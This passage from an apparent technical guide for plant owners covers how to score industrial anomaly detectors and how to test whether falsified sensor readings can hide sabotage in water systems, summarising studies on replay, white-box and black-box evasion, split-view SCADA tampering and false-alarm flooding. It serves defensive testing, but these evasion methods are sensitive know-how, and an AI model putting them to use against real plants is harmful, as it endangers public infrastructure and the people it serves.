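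The same monitor would score much better on a typical test dataset. Attacks make up about 12% of the test data in SWaT, a widely used water-treatment dataset, according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026). With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the monitor would have 99% precision and an F1 of 0.89 on that data, compared with an F1 of 0.15 in the plant, only because attacks are more common in the dataset. An owner therefore can't assume that precision or F1 from a published test will hold in a plant. Recall and false-alarm rate are a better starting point, though they also change if the plant behaves differently from the test data.

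Operators respond to alarms rather than to individual seconds, and one alarm may last for minutes. The year's 31,532 false seconds would produce 31,532 false alarms if each occurred in isolation, but only about 53 if they came in unbroken ten-minute bursts. That is about one a week, which a control room could manage. Precision is 8% in both cases when counted by the second. When counted by the alarm, with the attack as a single real one, it is about 0.003% for the isolated seconds and 2% for the bursts.

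If a test counts each alarm as one event, a detector can flag the entire test period as a single long alarm and catch every attack with hardly any false alarms. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out this flaw and addresses it with a composite F-score. The score combines precision, measured as the share of flagged seconds that fall within an attack, with recall, measured as the share of attacks in which the detector flags at least one second. In an acceptance test, an owner could get much the same protection by asking for both the number of false alarms per day and the total time spent in false alarm.

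The test also has to be long enough to estimate the false alarm rate. If a monitor runs for 30 days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days, at 95% confidence.

### Point adjustment

Many published scores use a much more generous rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the scorer counts the whole attack as flagged. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of such measures, gives the reasoning that an operator who gets an alarm at one point can examine the data around it and find the rest of the attack.

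If a detector flags one step of a 100-step attack and raises ten false alarms elsewhere, its recall before adjustment is 1%, its precision is 9% (1 ÷ 11), and its F1 is 0.02. After adjustment, all 100 attack steps count as detected, so recall rises to 100%, precision to 91% (100 ÷ 110), and F1 to 0.95. One alarm may well be enough for an operator, so the higher recall is defensible, but the higher precision isn't, because the operator still gets ten false alarms for every real one.

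A detector can therefore score very well by guessing. Garg and colleagues built a detector that gave every second a random score and ran it on WADI, a water-distribution dataset. Its F1 was 0.11 before adjustment and 0.96 afterwards, slightly above the best real detector in their study. It needed to flag only 0.17% of the seconds. At that rate, the chance of flagging at least one second of an attack lasting *L* seconds is 1 − (1 − 0.0017)^*L*. WADI's attacks last between 1.5 and 29 minutes, so the chance is 14% for the shortest and 95% for the longest. The long attacks contain most of the seconds that count towards the score.

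*Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the same on SWaT, where random guessing scored 0.218 before point adjustment and 0.963 after it. None of the seven published detectors it compared scored as high after adjustment. Point adjustment also doesn't penalize late detection. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), one detector flags the first three steps of a seven-step attack and another flags the fourth to the sixth, and both get a recall of 100%.

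Researchers have proposed several repairs. One, PA%K, credits the whole attack only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. Other variants require a hit within the first few steps, or credit only the steps after the first hit, so that late detection lowers the score. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether a random detector can still do well under the newer measures, using six benchmarks that did not include SWaT or WADI. In a single run, the random detector rarely came close to the best real detector under any of them. When Lyu kept the best of several random attempts, Affiliation-F1, which credits alarms for falling near an attack, became easy to game after three attempts. Measures based on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, became so after about ten. PA%K and measures based on precision and recall barely changed, with one exception at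 large numbers of attempts. A vendor who tries many settings and reports the best one does something similar, so an owner should ask how many settings the vendor tried.

Researchers still use point-adjusted scores. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports one alongside plain F1 and PA%K, while acknowledging that point adjustment can overestimate performance. To interpret an F1 above 0.9 on SWaT, readers need to know which scoring rule produced it.

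Even a plain F1 score is often a best case, because researchers commonly report each detector's F1 at whichever threshold worked best on the test data, as Sarfraz and colleagues did. Garg and colleagues note that finding this threshold requires knowing when the attacks happened, which a working plant can't know in advance.

### The main test datasets

Research in this area often uses the same four public datasets. The table's information comes mainly from Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, and, for HAI, from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis*.

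| Dataset | What it records | Normal operation | Attacks | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | A small working water-treatment plant in Singapore; 51 sensors and actuators | 7 days, every second | 36 in 4 days | Drift, an unsettled first day, mostly unconcealed attacks |
| WADI | A small water-distribution network built by the same team; 123 to 127 channels | 14 days, every second | 14 to 16 in 2 days, depending on who counts | Drift, faulty channels, different versions in different papers |
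| BATADAL | A simulated water network with seven tanks; 43 variables | 365 days, every hour | 7 in 87 days | Unrealistic recovery after attacks, almost no drift |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment linked to simulated power generation; 59 or 86 variables, depending on the version | 896,400 time steps | 50 in 284,400 time steps | Simple range checks catch most attacks |

One SWaT attack closely resembles the frozen reading in the tank example. The attackers fixed the level reading of the first tank at 700 mm and kept its outflow pump running for 20 minutes to drain it. The plant then took a long time to return to its normal cycle. An alarm during that recovery counts as false, although the plant is behaving unusually.

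Drift, a change in normal behaviour between the training and test periods, is a bigger problem. Kravchik and Shabtai compared each variable's distribution in the two periods and found large differences for many variables in SWaT, but close matches for all but one in BATADAL, which is simulated. This suggests that a detector tested only on simulated data may raise far more false alarms in a real plant. *DAICS* (2020) also found drift in WADI.

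Researchers often deal with drift by leaving out the sensors that changed. Kravchik and Shabtai removed 12 unstable variables from WADI, and they recommend using the test data, when available, to choose which variables to remove. This improves the score, but a plant owner can't know which sensors will drift next year. Leaving a sensor out also makes tampering with it harder to detect.

*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) found one WADI channel that stays at zero throughout the 14 days of normal operation and another that somebody recalibrated between the training and test files. Some papers also use only a subset of WADI's sensors, often without listing them. Sarfraz and colleagues got an F1 of 0.501 from a simple detector with all 127 channels and 0.655 from the same detector with a popular selection of 112. They also want researchers to stop using SWaT as a benchmark, but they base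 this partly on a personal communication that readers can't check.

In BATADAL, the attackers replay old readings to SCADA to hide their actions, which makes the dataset useful for studying concealment. But after an attack meant to make a tank overflow, the network immediately returns to its usual cycle, as if there were no extra water. Hourly readings are also slow for this kind of attack, since the example tank could go from 1.70 m to overflowing between one reading and the next.

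### Learned detectors against simple rules

Many of the attacks in these datasets are so conspicuous that very simple rules can detect them. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) wrote four rules that check one sensor or actuator at a time. The rules check the range of its values, how fast they change, how long they stay the same and how often each one occurs. The limits for each rule come from normal operation, plus a generous margin.

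On SWaT, the range check alone caught 23 of the 36 attacks, and the four rules together caught 27. Twelve published detectors with more complex designs caught 25 on average, and the best caught 32. A difference of two attacks out of 36 is weak evidence, and the researchers had left out seven drifting sensors and actuators. Still, a complex detector that only matches a range check is hard to justify, because operators can understand the range check and correct it by hand.

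In the tank example, the level normally stays between 1.40 and 2.00 m, and the margin would widen that range to 1.10–2.30 m. A reading frozen at 1.70 m passes, and so does its rate of change of zero, which lies between the normal rates of fall and rise. The rule on how long a value stays the same applies only to values with a few possible states, such as the pump's. The pump normally runs for 20 minutes at a time, so this rule would raise an alarm soon after minute 20, about ten minutes before the water reaches the float switch.

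The rate-of-change rule shows how misleading F1 can be. It detected 25 of the SWaT attacks (69%), but its F1 was 0.01 because it flags only the moment when a reading jumps and misses the rest of the attack. It also raised 64 false alarms, so the low score is partly justified.

On HAI, the range check caught 86% of the 50 attacks with seven false alarms. A neural network that Wolsing and colleagues transferred from SWaT caught 4%. This is probably due more to the difficulty of setting up such a network for a new plant than to the limits of learning, but a plant owner would face the same difficulty. On WADI the gap was much smaller, with the four rules together catching 64% and the network 57%.

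A simple rule can also fail badly. Sarfraz and colleagues ran a range check on SWaT with no margin and got an F1 of 0.231, barely better than guessing. Wolsing and colleagues used a margin, left out the drifting sensors, and got 0.78, so preparing the data can matter more than choosing the model.

A stronger baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that long predates deep learning. It finds a small number of weighted sums of the readings that account for most of their variation, then reconstructs the readings from those sums. As with an autoencoder, the reconstruction error is the alarm score. In the comparison by Sarfraz and colleagues, PCA had an F1 of 0.833 on SWaT, and the best published deep detector had 0.810. On the full version of WADI, the scores were 0.501 and 0.347. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research*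 (2021) attributes PCA's success on SWaT to the many linear relations between its sensors and actuators. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained simple linear models to imitate several deep detectors, and the imitations scored about as well as the originals.

*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), a more recent comparison, is more favourable to neural networks. The table gives its results on a scale from 0 to 100. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on choosing a good one.

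| Detector | SWaT, F1 | SWaT, precision–recall area | WADI, F1 | WADI, precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.9 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| PCA | 34.8 | 77.1 | 32.8 | 29.1 |
| Autoencoder | 31.4 | 76.3 | 24.4 | 18.9 |
| Convolutional network | 41.6 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 35.4 |
| LSTM (a network with memory) | 41.6 | 81.9 | 29.3 | 35.5 |

The convolutional network and the LSTM narrowly beat PCA on three of the four measures, and the autoencoder did worse than PCA on all four. PCA's F1 on SWaT is less than half the score Sarfraz and colleagues reported, presumably because the two studies set thresholds and prepared the data differently. F1 scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the dataset has the same name. The study also supports Lyu's warning about affiliation-F1, since random guessing scored 69 on SWaT by that measure and the convolutional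 network only 12.

Wolsing (2026) concluded in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* that the field concentrates on complex methods with little justification. Combining several detectors worked better than using the single best one, and reduced false alarms. A plant owner can reasonably require a learned monitor to beat both a range check and PCA on the plant's own data, with every threshold fixed beforehand, and use the simpler method if it doesn't.

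### Whether explanations point to the right sensor

An alarm from a plant with 51 sensors and actuators is of limited use if operators don't know where to look. Many detectors therefore come with an attribution method, which ranks the sensors and actuators by how much each contributed to the alarm. The simplest method ranks them by reconstruction error.

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested such rankings on 156 manipulations, 67 of them from SWaT and WADI and the rest from a simulated chemical plant. With three kinds of neural detector, the manipulated component had the largest error in only 24% to 39% of the detected cases. In about a third of cases, it wasn't among the top ten. Earlier work had reported that the manipulated component ranked among the top few about 80% of the time, but that work covered only ten attacks.

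Timing explains part of the problem. Right after an attack starts, most of the data in the detector's window is still normal. If the detector takes minutes to respond, the disturbance will have spread by then, and many other readings will look wrong too. In one SWaT attack, the attackers falsified a chemical sensor and caused a filtration stage to shut down. The detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, and by then much of the plant had reacted.

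More elaborate attribution methods alter the detector's inputs slightly and measure how its output changes. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) calls three of the best known, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, impractical for large water systems because they neglect the interactions between sensors and actuators. Fung and colleagues had more success with LEMNA, which ranked the manipulated component in the top 8% to 11% on average when they gave it data that began exactly when the attack did. Nobody knows that starting time during an attack, so the method may be more useful to investigators afterwards.

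Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate the usefulness of possible explanations from 1 to 5. A list of ten components that omitted the manipulated one 5% of the time scored 4.3. When the list omitted it 40% of the time, close to the rate for ranking by error on SWaT, the score fell to 1.6. Showing all 34 components in the example scored 2.4. The sample is very small, but the answers suggest that an unreliable short list can be worse than none.

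Simple rules do better here because each one applies to a single component. In the study by Wolsing and colleagues, the rate-of-change rule identified the component under attack in 21 of the 25 attacks it detected, and the range check did so in 18 of 23. These figures come from SWaT alone, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Fung and colleagues.

Another approach is to learn rules that people can read. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) recovers a PLC's control logic as formulas from its inputs and outputs, without access to its program. An alarm then identifies the rule that the PLC has broken. For the tank, it might report that the pump is still running although the level reading is above 2.00 m, which would be a clear sign of an altered program. But the method relies on genuine sensor readings, so it can't detect an intruder who sends the PLC a false level.

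Some developers now use large language models to explain alarms. In *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), a set of rules decides whether to raise an alarm, and the language model only explains it afterwards. This design is sensible because a bad explanation can't suppress an alarm. It could still send a technician to the wrong pump, so an owner should also score the explanations by staging faults at known sensors and counting how often the text names the right sensor.

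## Testing whether sabotage can be hidden from an anomaly detector

The staged disturbances that show how much a monitor detects can also test whether it can be deceived. The tester repeats each disturbance with false readings of the kind an attacker might send and checks whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

### What counts as hiding a disturbance

Erba and colleagues define the test formally. Suppose that something is wrong in the plant and that the readings *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ raise an alarm. The tester looks for changes *δ*₁, *δ*₂, …, *δ*ₙ to those readings that make the alarm stop. The change has to be zero for every sensor that the attacker could not alter. For a detector based on reconstruction error, the changes hide the disturbance if

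(1/*n*) × [(*x̂*₁ − *x*₁ − *δ*₁)² + … + (*x̂*ₙ − *x*ₙ − *δ*ₙ)²] ≤ θ

where *x̂*ᵢ is the detector's reconstruction of reading *i* and θ is its threshold. The detector computes each reconstruction from the altered readings, so a change that reduces the error at one sensor may increase it at another.

In the tank example, suppose an intruder has removed the rule that stops the pump at 2.00 m and can also alter the level reading on its way from the PLC to SCADA. Altering the level reading alone won't hide the overflow for long, because after the pump has run for 20 minutes, no level between 1.40 and 2.00 m is consistent with the pump still being on and an inflow of 36 m³/h. If the intruder can also alter the readings for the pump's state and the inflow, SCADA can keep showing ordinary cycles while the tank overflows.

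Only disturbances that the detector catches when given true readings should count toward the success rate for hiding sabotage. If the detector catches 16 out of 20 and the tester then hides 12 of those 16, the success rate is 12 out of 16, because the four that the detector missed needed no hiding.

### What makes a test realistic

A tester who may change every sensor reading can deceive almost any detector, so a successful deception means little unless the test limits what can be changed. The most important limit is the number of sensors the tester may alter. A pumping station may be kilometres from the reservoir it fills and have its own PLC, so an intruder at one site may have no access to the other. Erba and colleagues chose the alterable sensors in two ways. They first picked the sensors that mattered most to the attack, which is the best case for the attacker. They also tested with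 all the sensors connected to one PLC, which is closer to the access an intruder would have.

The false values also have to agree with the readings the attacker cannot alter. For example, a level of 1.70 m is normal in itself, but not after the pump has been running for 25 minutes.

The false readings must also be consistent over time. Ghosh and colleagues limit how much the false part of a reading may change from one step to the next. Many detectors examine overlapping windows of data, so the reading from 10:00:05 may appear in several of them. It must have the same false value in each, or the test lets the attacker change a reading after sending it.

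Finally, each false value has to be ready before the next reading is due. In tests by Erba and colleagues, a search that used the detector's internals took an average of 0.60 seconds per step for WADI, which records every second. The standard deviation was 0.41 seconds, so some steps probably took more than a second. A neural network trained in advance took 5 milliseconds.

### Old readings and tailored ones

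Erba and colleagues compared three ways of producing false readings. The simplest replayed normal readings from the same time on an earlier day, much as Stuxnet did. The second, the white-box search, looked for values within each sensor's normal range that lowered the reconstruction error. The third, a black-box method, used a neural network trained on the plant's normal data to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones, without any information from the detector. The table gives the detector's recall, which was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI before any concealment. Lower recall is better for the attacker.

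| Sensors altered | Replay | White-box search | Black-box network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, best 35 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| BATADAL, best 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, best 60 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| WADI, best 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

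A full replay hid attacks very well, but a partial one often made them easier to detect, because the replayed readings didn't match the current ones. With 25 of BATADAL's 43 sensors replayed, the detector's recall rose to 0.94. Erba and colleagues concluded that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings. This conclusion fits BATADAL better than WADI, where replaying only the four best sensors still cut recall by a third.

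In the worst case, a white-box attacker who could alter the four most useful of WADI's 82 sensors cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The black-box attacker cut it to 0.27 by altering four sensors. An attacker who could read and alter data from only one PLC still cut it to 0.45.

The black-box attacker also needed little data. Trained on a tenth of WADI's normal records, about 32 hours, the attacker's network cut the detector's recall to 0.24, slightly lower than when trained on all of them. An intruder could therefore learn enough in days rather than months, at least in a small plant with a repetitive process. The same method also worked against other types of detector. With all 43 BATADAL sensors, it cut the recall of an LSTM from 0.63 to 0.12 and that of a convolutional network from 0.67 to 0.18.

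These figures count time steps, so they don't show how many attacks went entirely undetected. A detector that flags 12% of a ten-minute attack still gives an operator 72 seconds of alarm, and if those come at the start, the attacker has failed to hide the sabotage.

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector live on the WADI equipment. They tampered with actuators five times. The detector caught four of the five attacks when it received the true sensor readings, and none when it received falsified ones. This showed that the methods for falsifying readings were fast enough for a working plant. But the test was easy for the attacker, since the researchers could alter the readings from all 62 sensors in use, and they simulated the changes instead of intercepting the traffic.

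### When the false reading also goes to the controller

Kravchik and Shabtai had come to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2019. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights. They took 18 SWaT attacks that relied on false sensor readings and searched for versions that would raise no alarm. The search could deceive a detector that monitored a single level sensor. In one attack, a falsely high level reading causes a tank to run empty, and the search found a version that still emptied the tank but raised no alarm. When they added a second variable to the detector, the search could still avoid the alarm, but only by changing the level reading so much that the tank would no longer have run empty. When they limited the changes to 0.05, the search failed every time.

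The results differ mainly because of the attacker's position. Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker alters a reading before it reaches the PLC, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. To keep the pump running, the tank's level reading has to stay below 2.00 m. But with the pump on and 18 m³ an hour flowing out, the only level that fits the other readings rises by 3 cm a minute. A false reading that rises at this rate is almost the same as the true level, so it reaches 2.00 m on time and the PLC stops the pump.

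Erba's attacker alters what the PLC reports to SCADA, so the PLC and the detector can receive different values. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) calls this a split view, in which the supervisory records look harmless while the controller's records keep the attack's values. The false readings then only have to get past the detector, and the damage comes from something else, such as an altered program.

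Kravchik and Shabtai argued that the attacker they assumed was more realistic, because sensors are often spread over a large area while the PLC sits in a guarded building. But in the 2026 attacks, intruders altered control programs and SCADA displays, which is much closer to a split view. No public report describes them tampering with the line between a sensor and a PLC. An owner should therefore test the split view first.

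However, false readings can be both harmful and plausible even when the PLC receives them too. In the earlier tank example, the intruder falsified both the level and the outflow on their way to the PLC, and the pump kept running while all the readings agreed. Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledged that there might be attacks they had not tried, and that they could not test the physical effects on real equipment. A failed search for a hidden attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better method might have succeeded. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites work by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks from an LSTM detector on the same SWaT plant by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

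### Fourteen detectors and a black-box attacker

The broadest recent test is FEVA-ICS, which Ghosh and colleagues published in June 2026. It covers 14 detectors, from simple decision trees to deep networks, with ten tested on SWaT and four on BATADAL. The attacker doesn't know what kind of model the detector uses or how it prepares its data, but can see whether a set of readings raises an alert. The attacker can alter every sensor but not on/off actuators such as pumps.

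The framework has two families of attack. The query-based one, CorrShift, adds a small constant to each sensor's readings over a batch, which lasts one minute in SWaT. Sensors that normally rise and fall together shift in the same direction. CorrShift tries several such shifts and keeps the one that causes the most detector errors. In the published tests, the shift was 1% of a sensor's range.

In the other family, the attacker trains a substitute for the detector, uses it to work out false readings, and sends them to the real detector. For nine of the 14 detectors, a simple neural network matched the original's output more than 95% of the time. The exceptions were one decision tree on SWaT and all four BATADAL detectors.

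The table shows the results for CorrShift. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall and from the share of attack data in each dataset.

| Detector | Recall, true readings | Recall, false readings | Normal time steps flagged, false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWaT** | | | |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.98 | 0 | 100% |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 1.00 | 100% |
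| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 0.85 | 0 | 43% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.69 | 0 | 86% |
| Decision tree | 0.93 | 0 | 100% |
| Neural network with a smoothing filter | 0.85 | 0.98 | 37% |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.80 | 0 | 100% |
| Deep neural network | 0.70 | 0 | 99% |
| Convolutional network | 0.99 | 0 | 100% |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 0 | 100% |
| **BATADAL** | | | |
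| Decision tree | 0.51 | 0 | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.55 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Kernel regression | 0.63 | 0 | 100% |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | 0.59 | 0.37 | 75% |

The attacker could hide essentially every attack from ten of the 14 detectors. The support vector machine flagged everything, including normal operation, so its alarms no longer carried any information. Ghosh and colleagues still describe it as one of two detectors that kept some robustness, because its recall stayed high. The network with a smoothing filter did best; it continued to catch attacks but raised false alarms more than a third of the time.

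A 1% shift can reverse nearly all of a detector's classifications, and ordinary calibration errors can be that large. The shifts were chosen to do harm, so a random error would usually do less, but an owner could easily check the effect by shifting each sensor's readings by 1% in turn. Some of the detectors performed poorly even with true readings. The decision tree on BATADAL missed half of the attack steps, and only one in six of the steps it flagged belonged to an attack.

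The substitute models were less effective. They left the random forest's recall at about 0.71, whereas CorrShift reduced it to zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the substitute models could change attack readings by only 0.1%. But recall stayed between 0.71 and 0.79 when Ghosh and colleagues raised the limit to 10%, so the small limit doesn't seem to explain the weaker results.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether false readings made for one detector deceive another. The transfer rate is the share of readings that the second detector gets wrong.

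| Made for | Sent to | Substitute-model method | CorrShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | Random forest | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | Decision tree (BATADAL) | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree (BATADAL) | Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Decision tree (SWaT) | Convolutional network | 0.12 | 0.12 |

They took the low rate in the last row as a sign that readings don't transfer well between a detector that works on windows of data and one that works on single time steps. But the convolutional network may have classified everything as normal, which would mean the false readings hid every attack. Attacks make up 12.14% of the SWaT data, and the transfer rate was exactly 0.1214 for both methods, as it would be in that case. A transfer rate combines missed attacks and false alarms, so testers should report them separately. With only four pairs, it's too early to conclude that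 running two different detectors side by side gives much protection.

Like Kravchik and Shabtai, Ghosh and colleagues worked with recorded data, which can't show how the PLC would have reacted to the false values. A 1% shift might have little effect during most of the tank's cycle, but near 2.00 m it would change the time at which the pump stops.

### Whether an attacker can practise on the detector

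CorrShift requires the attacker to see the detector's output, which Erba and colleagues assumed was impossible. Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, also assume that the attacker can't see the output, since a detector usually sits in a protected part of the network. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the attacker can learn the output by probing the detector or quietly watching for alerts.

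Probing the detector on a live plant would be slow and conspicuous. CorrShift makes roughly one attempt per alterable sensor for each batch, so a one-minute batch from SWaT's 25 sensors needs about 25 attempts. If the attacker could submit readings only through the plant's own data feed, working out one minute of false readings would take about 25 minutes, and the state of the process would have changed by then. Many of the failed attempts would also set off alarms in the control room.

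However, an intruder can practise in ways that are less likely to be noticed. One who has copied the model's file, or bought the same product, can try as many inputs as they like on their own computer. One who can read the alarm log in SCADA can see which ordinary events set off the detector. If false alarms are already common, a few more caused by practice may not attract attention. In Erba's live test, the detector raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven quiet hours.

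An attacker may not need feedback. Erba's black-box network had none and still cut the detector's recall by more than half when it could alter all the sensors. Having no feedback is the more realistic assumption for most attackers, but it doesn't make the detector safe. An owner could run the main test without feedback, then repeat it with feedback to cover the resident attacker in the threat model. The owner could then judge how likely the staff are to notice from the number of attempts and of alarms raised along the way. It also makes sense to keep the alarm log where an intruder on the plant network can't read it.

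### Detectors that watch the network

Galli and colleagues tested network intrusion detectors rather than detectors of process data. Their attacker controlled one device and could delay its malicious messages slightly or pad them with meaningless bytes, within the rules of the Modbus protocol. Three types of classifier were almost perfect on unaltered traffic but detected less than half of the altered malicious traffic in 31 of 45 cases.

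*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that changes the arrival times of network messages but not the values in them. A test that alters only sensor values would not cover this attack, so an owner who relies on a network detector also needs tests that alter message timing.

### Flooding operators with false alarms

CorrShift was even better at causing false alarms than at concealing attacks. It made all 14 detectors flag at least 37% of normal time steps, and ten flag 99% or more. The network with the smoothing filter had the lowest rate, 37%, which amounts to almost nine hours of false alarms a day. With true readings, the same network flagged about 0.5% of normal time steps, or less than eight minutes a day.

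Flooding a detector with false alarms takes far less skill than hiding an attack from it. Anyone who can alter a single reading can set off an alarm by reporting an impossible level, which no detector should ignore. But operators will soon recognise an impossible value as a sign of a broken sensor or tampering. Small, plausible changes are more damaging because the alarms they cause look like detector errors, and operators are likely to respond by raising the alarm threshold. A higher threshold makes it easier to hide a real attack.

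The test should therefore include the operators. Testers can feed the detector misleading readings during an exercise, stage a real disturbance, and measure how long the staff take to find it. The result depends on the model, but also on how the control room groups repeated alarms and who is authorized to change the threshold.

### Choosing which sensors to alter

WADI's 82 sensors can form about 1.75 million groups of four, so a tester needs a way to choose among them. It is sensible to start with sensors that share a PLC, since one break-in could expose all the sensors on it. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to rank the remaining groups.

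They consider an attacker who wants to mislead a second model that uses the same readings, for example one that judges the condition of a pump. For each group of sensors, they compute a visibility margin, Γ, which is the smallest change in the detector's error signals per unit of harm:

Γ = min ‖*Jb*‖ over all changes *b* for which *u*·*b* = 1

Here *b* is a small change to the sensors in the group, *J* describes how the detector's error signals respond to it, and *u* describes how much harm it does. If Γ is zero, the attacker can do harm that the detector can't detect, at least for small changes.

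Suppose the tank's detector checks only whether the reported gain in water equals inflow minus outflow, and the attacker does harm by making the reported gain too low. If the attacker lowers the reported gain from 18 to 0 m³/h and can alter nothing else, the detector's error grows by 18 m³/h, so Γ is 1. If the attacker can also raise the outflow reading from 18 to 36 m³/h, the error stays at zero, so Γ is 0.

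Chebolu and colleagues tested whether sabotage could be hidden from anomaly detectors on a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors. One PCA-based detector caught 82.8% of random changes to a single sensor. But in 64.7% of the combinations of sensor group and task they examined, there was a harmful change it couldn't detect. Testing a detector with random errors therefore shows little about whether it would catch deliberate ones.

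Ranking cases by the margin also reduced the number of checks needed to find failures. Of the 680 cases held back for the test, 94 were real failures, in which a false reading produced a wrongly reassuring answer without an alarm. In ten checks, ranking by the margin found a median of four failures, compared with two when ranking by how close the detector already was to an alarm and none in random order. A simpler ranking, by how strongly each group affects the second model, also found four. Unlike that ranking, the margin shows which combinations of readings the detector checks poorly, so the owner knows where another sensor would help.

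Two more complex detectors, both neural networks, had no complete blind spots of this kind, but Chebolu and colleagues still found between 24 and 39 vulnerable combinations out of 128 in each run. The margin describes only small changes around one operating state and does not estimate the probability of an attack, so a tester still has to try the full attack on each group identified this way.

### What adversarial training has achieved

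Adversarial training means adding deliberately altered examples, correctly labelled, to a model's training data. The published results for plant monitors are weak. Ghosh and colleagues tested 14 detectors, two of which were adversarially trained. The adversarially trained naive Bayes model caught no more hidden attacks than the ordinary version, and it flagged all normal operation, while the ordinary version flagged 43%. Adversarial training raised the decision tree's recall on hidden attacks from zero to 0.37, but the tree still flagged three-quarters of normal operation.

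In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) generated 112,480 altered examples from SWaT's attack data, added them to the normal data, and trained three types of classifier. A model trained this way reached 95% accuracy on SWaT's attacks, which is a more encouraging result, but it doesn't show that the model resists evasion. The altered examples came from the same recorded attacks used in the test, so the model had in effect learned from close copies of the test data. Nobody had tried to conceal the attacks in the test, and a model that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate on the same data. The result may show that altered copies of known attacks are useful training data.

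Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not apply to detectors trained only on normal operation, because there are no attack examples to alter. Kravchik and Shabtai found that adding random noise to an autoencoder's input made their search for false readings harder. The noise may have made the detector harder to deceive, or it may only have interfered with that search method. They did not test it against an attacker who allowed for the noise. An owner shouldn't accept either technique as proof of resistance without a new test designed to deceive the modified model.

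### What a test report should state

Published studies often leave out details that an owner needs to compare results. The table lists what a report should contain, with invented entries for the tank.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Detector and settings | Version, threshold of 0.001 and 60-second average, all fixed before the test |
| Detection with true readings | 16 of 20 staged disturbances; one false alarm a week |
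| Attacker's position | Between the PLC and SCADA |
| Attacker's access | Reads all values; alters only the level |
| Attacker's knowledge | Has a week of normal data; doesn't know the model and gets no feedback |
| Limits on false values | Within the normal range, consistent over time, ready within one second |
| Methods tried | Replay and a black-box network, two days of work each; altered message timing not tested |
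| Concealment | Of the 16 disturbances, 3 raised no alarm and 2 raised one only after the water reached the rim |
| Physical effect | Measured on a test rig, where the water reached the rim in all 5 of these cases |
| Attempts and alarms | 40 attempts, of which 31 raised an alarm |
| False alarms | 5 hours a day when the attacker tried to cause them |

The report should give results for each disturbance as well as an average, because an overflow matters more than a brief drop in pressure. It should also record whether anyone checked the physical effect. Without that check, an attack may count as a success even if Kravchik and Shabtai would call it harmless or the plant's own controls would have stopped it.

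If a tester fails to hide any of 16 disturbances, and those 16 are typical of what could happen, the same methods could still hide up to 17% of all the disturbances that could happen, at 95% confidence. A more skilful attacker might hide more. The owner also has to repeat the test after each retraining, because retraining changes both the model's reconstructions and the threshold.

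## Testing fault diagnosis and failure prediction against false readings

An attacker can cause more kinds of error in fault diagnosis and failure prediction than in anomaly detection, because the output is the name of a fault or the time left before failure, not just an alarm. False readings can make a developing fault look like normal operation, make one fault look like another, or make a healthy machine look close to failure. Staff may then keep a worn pump running, replace the wrong part or shut down equipment unnecessarily.

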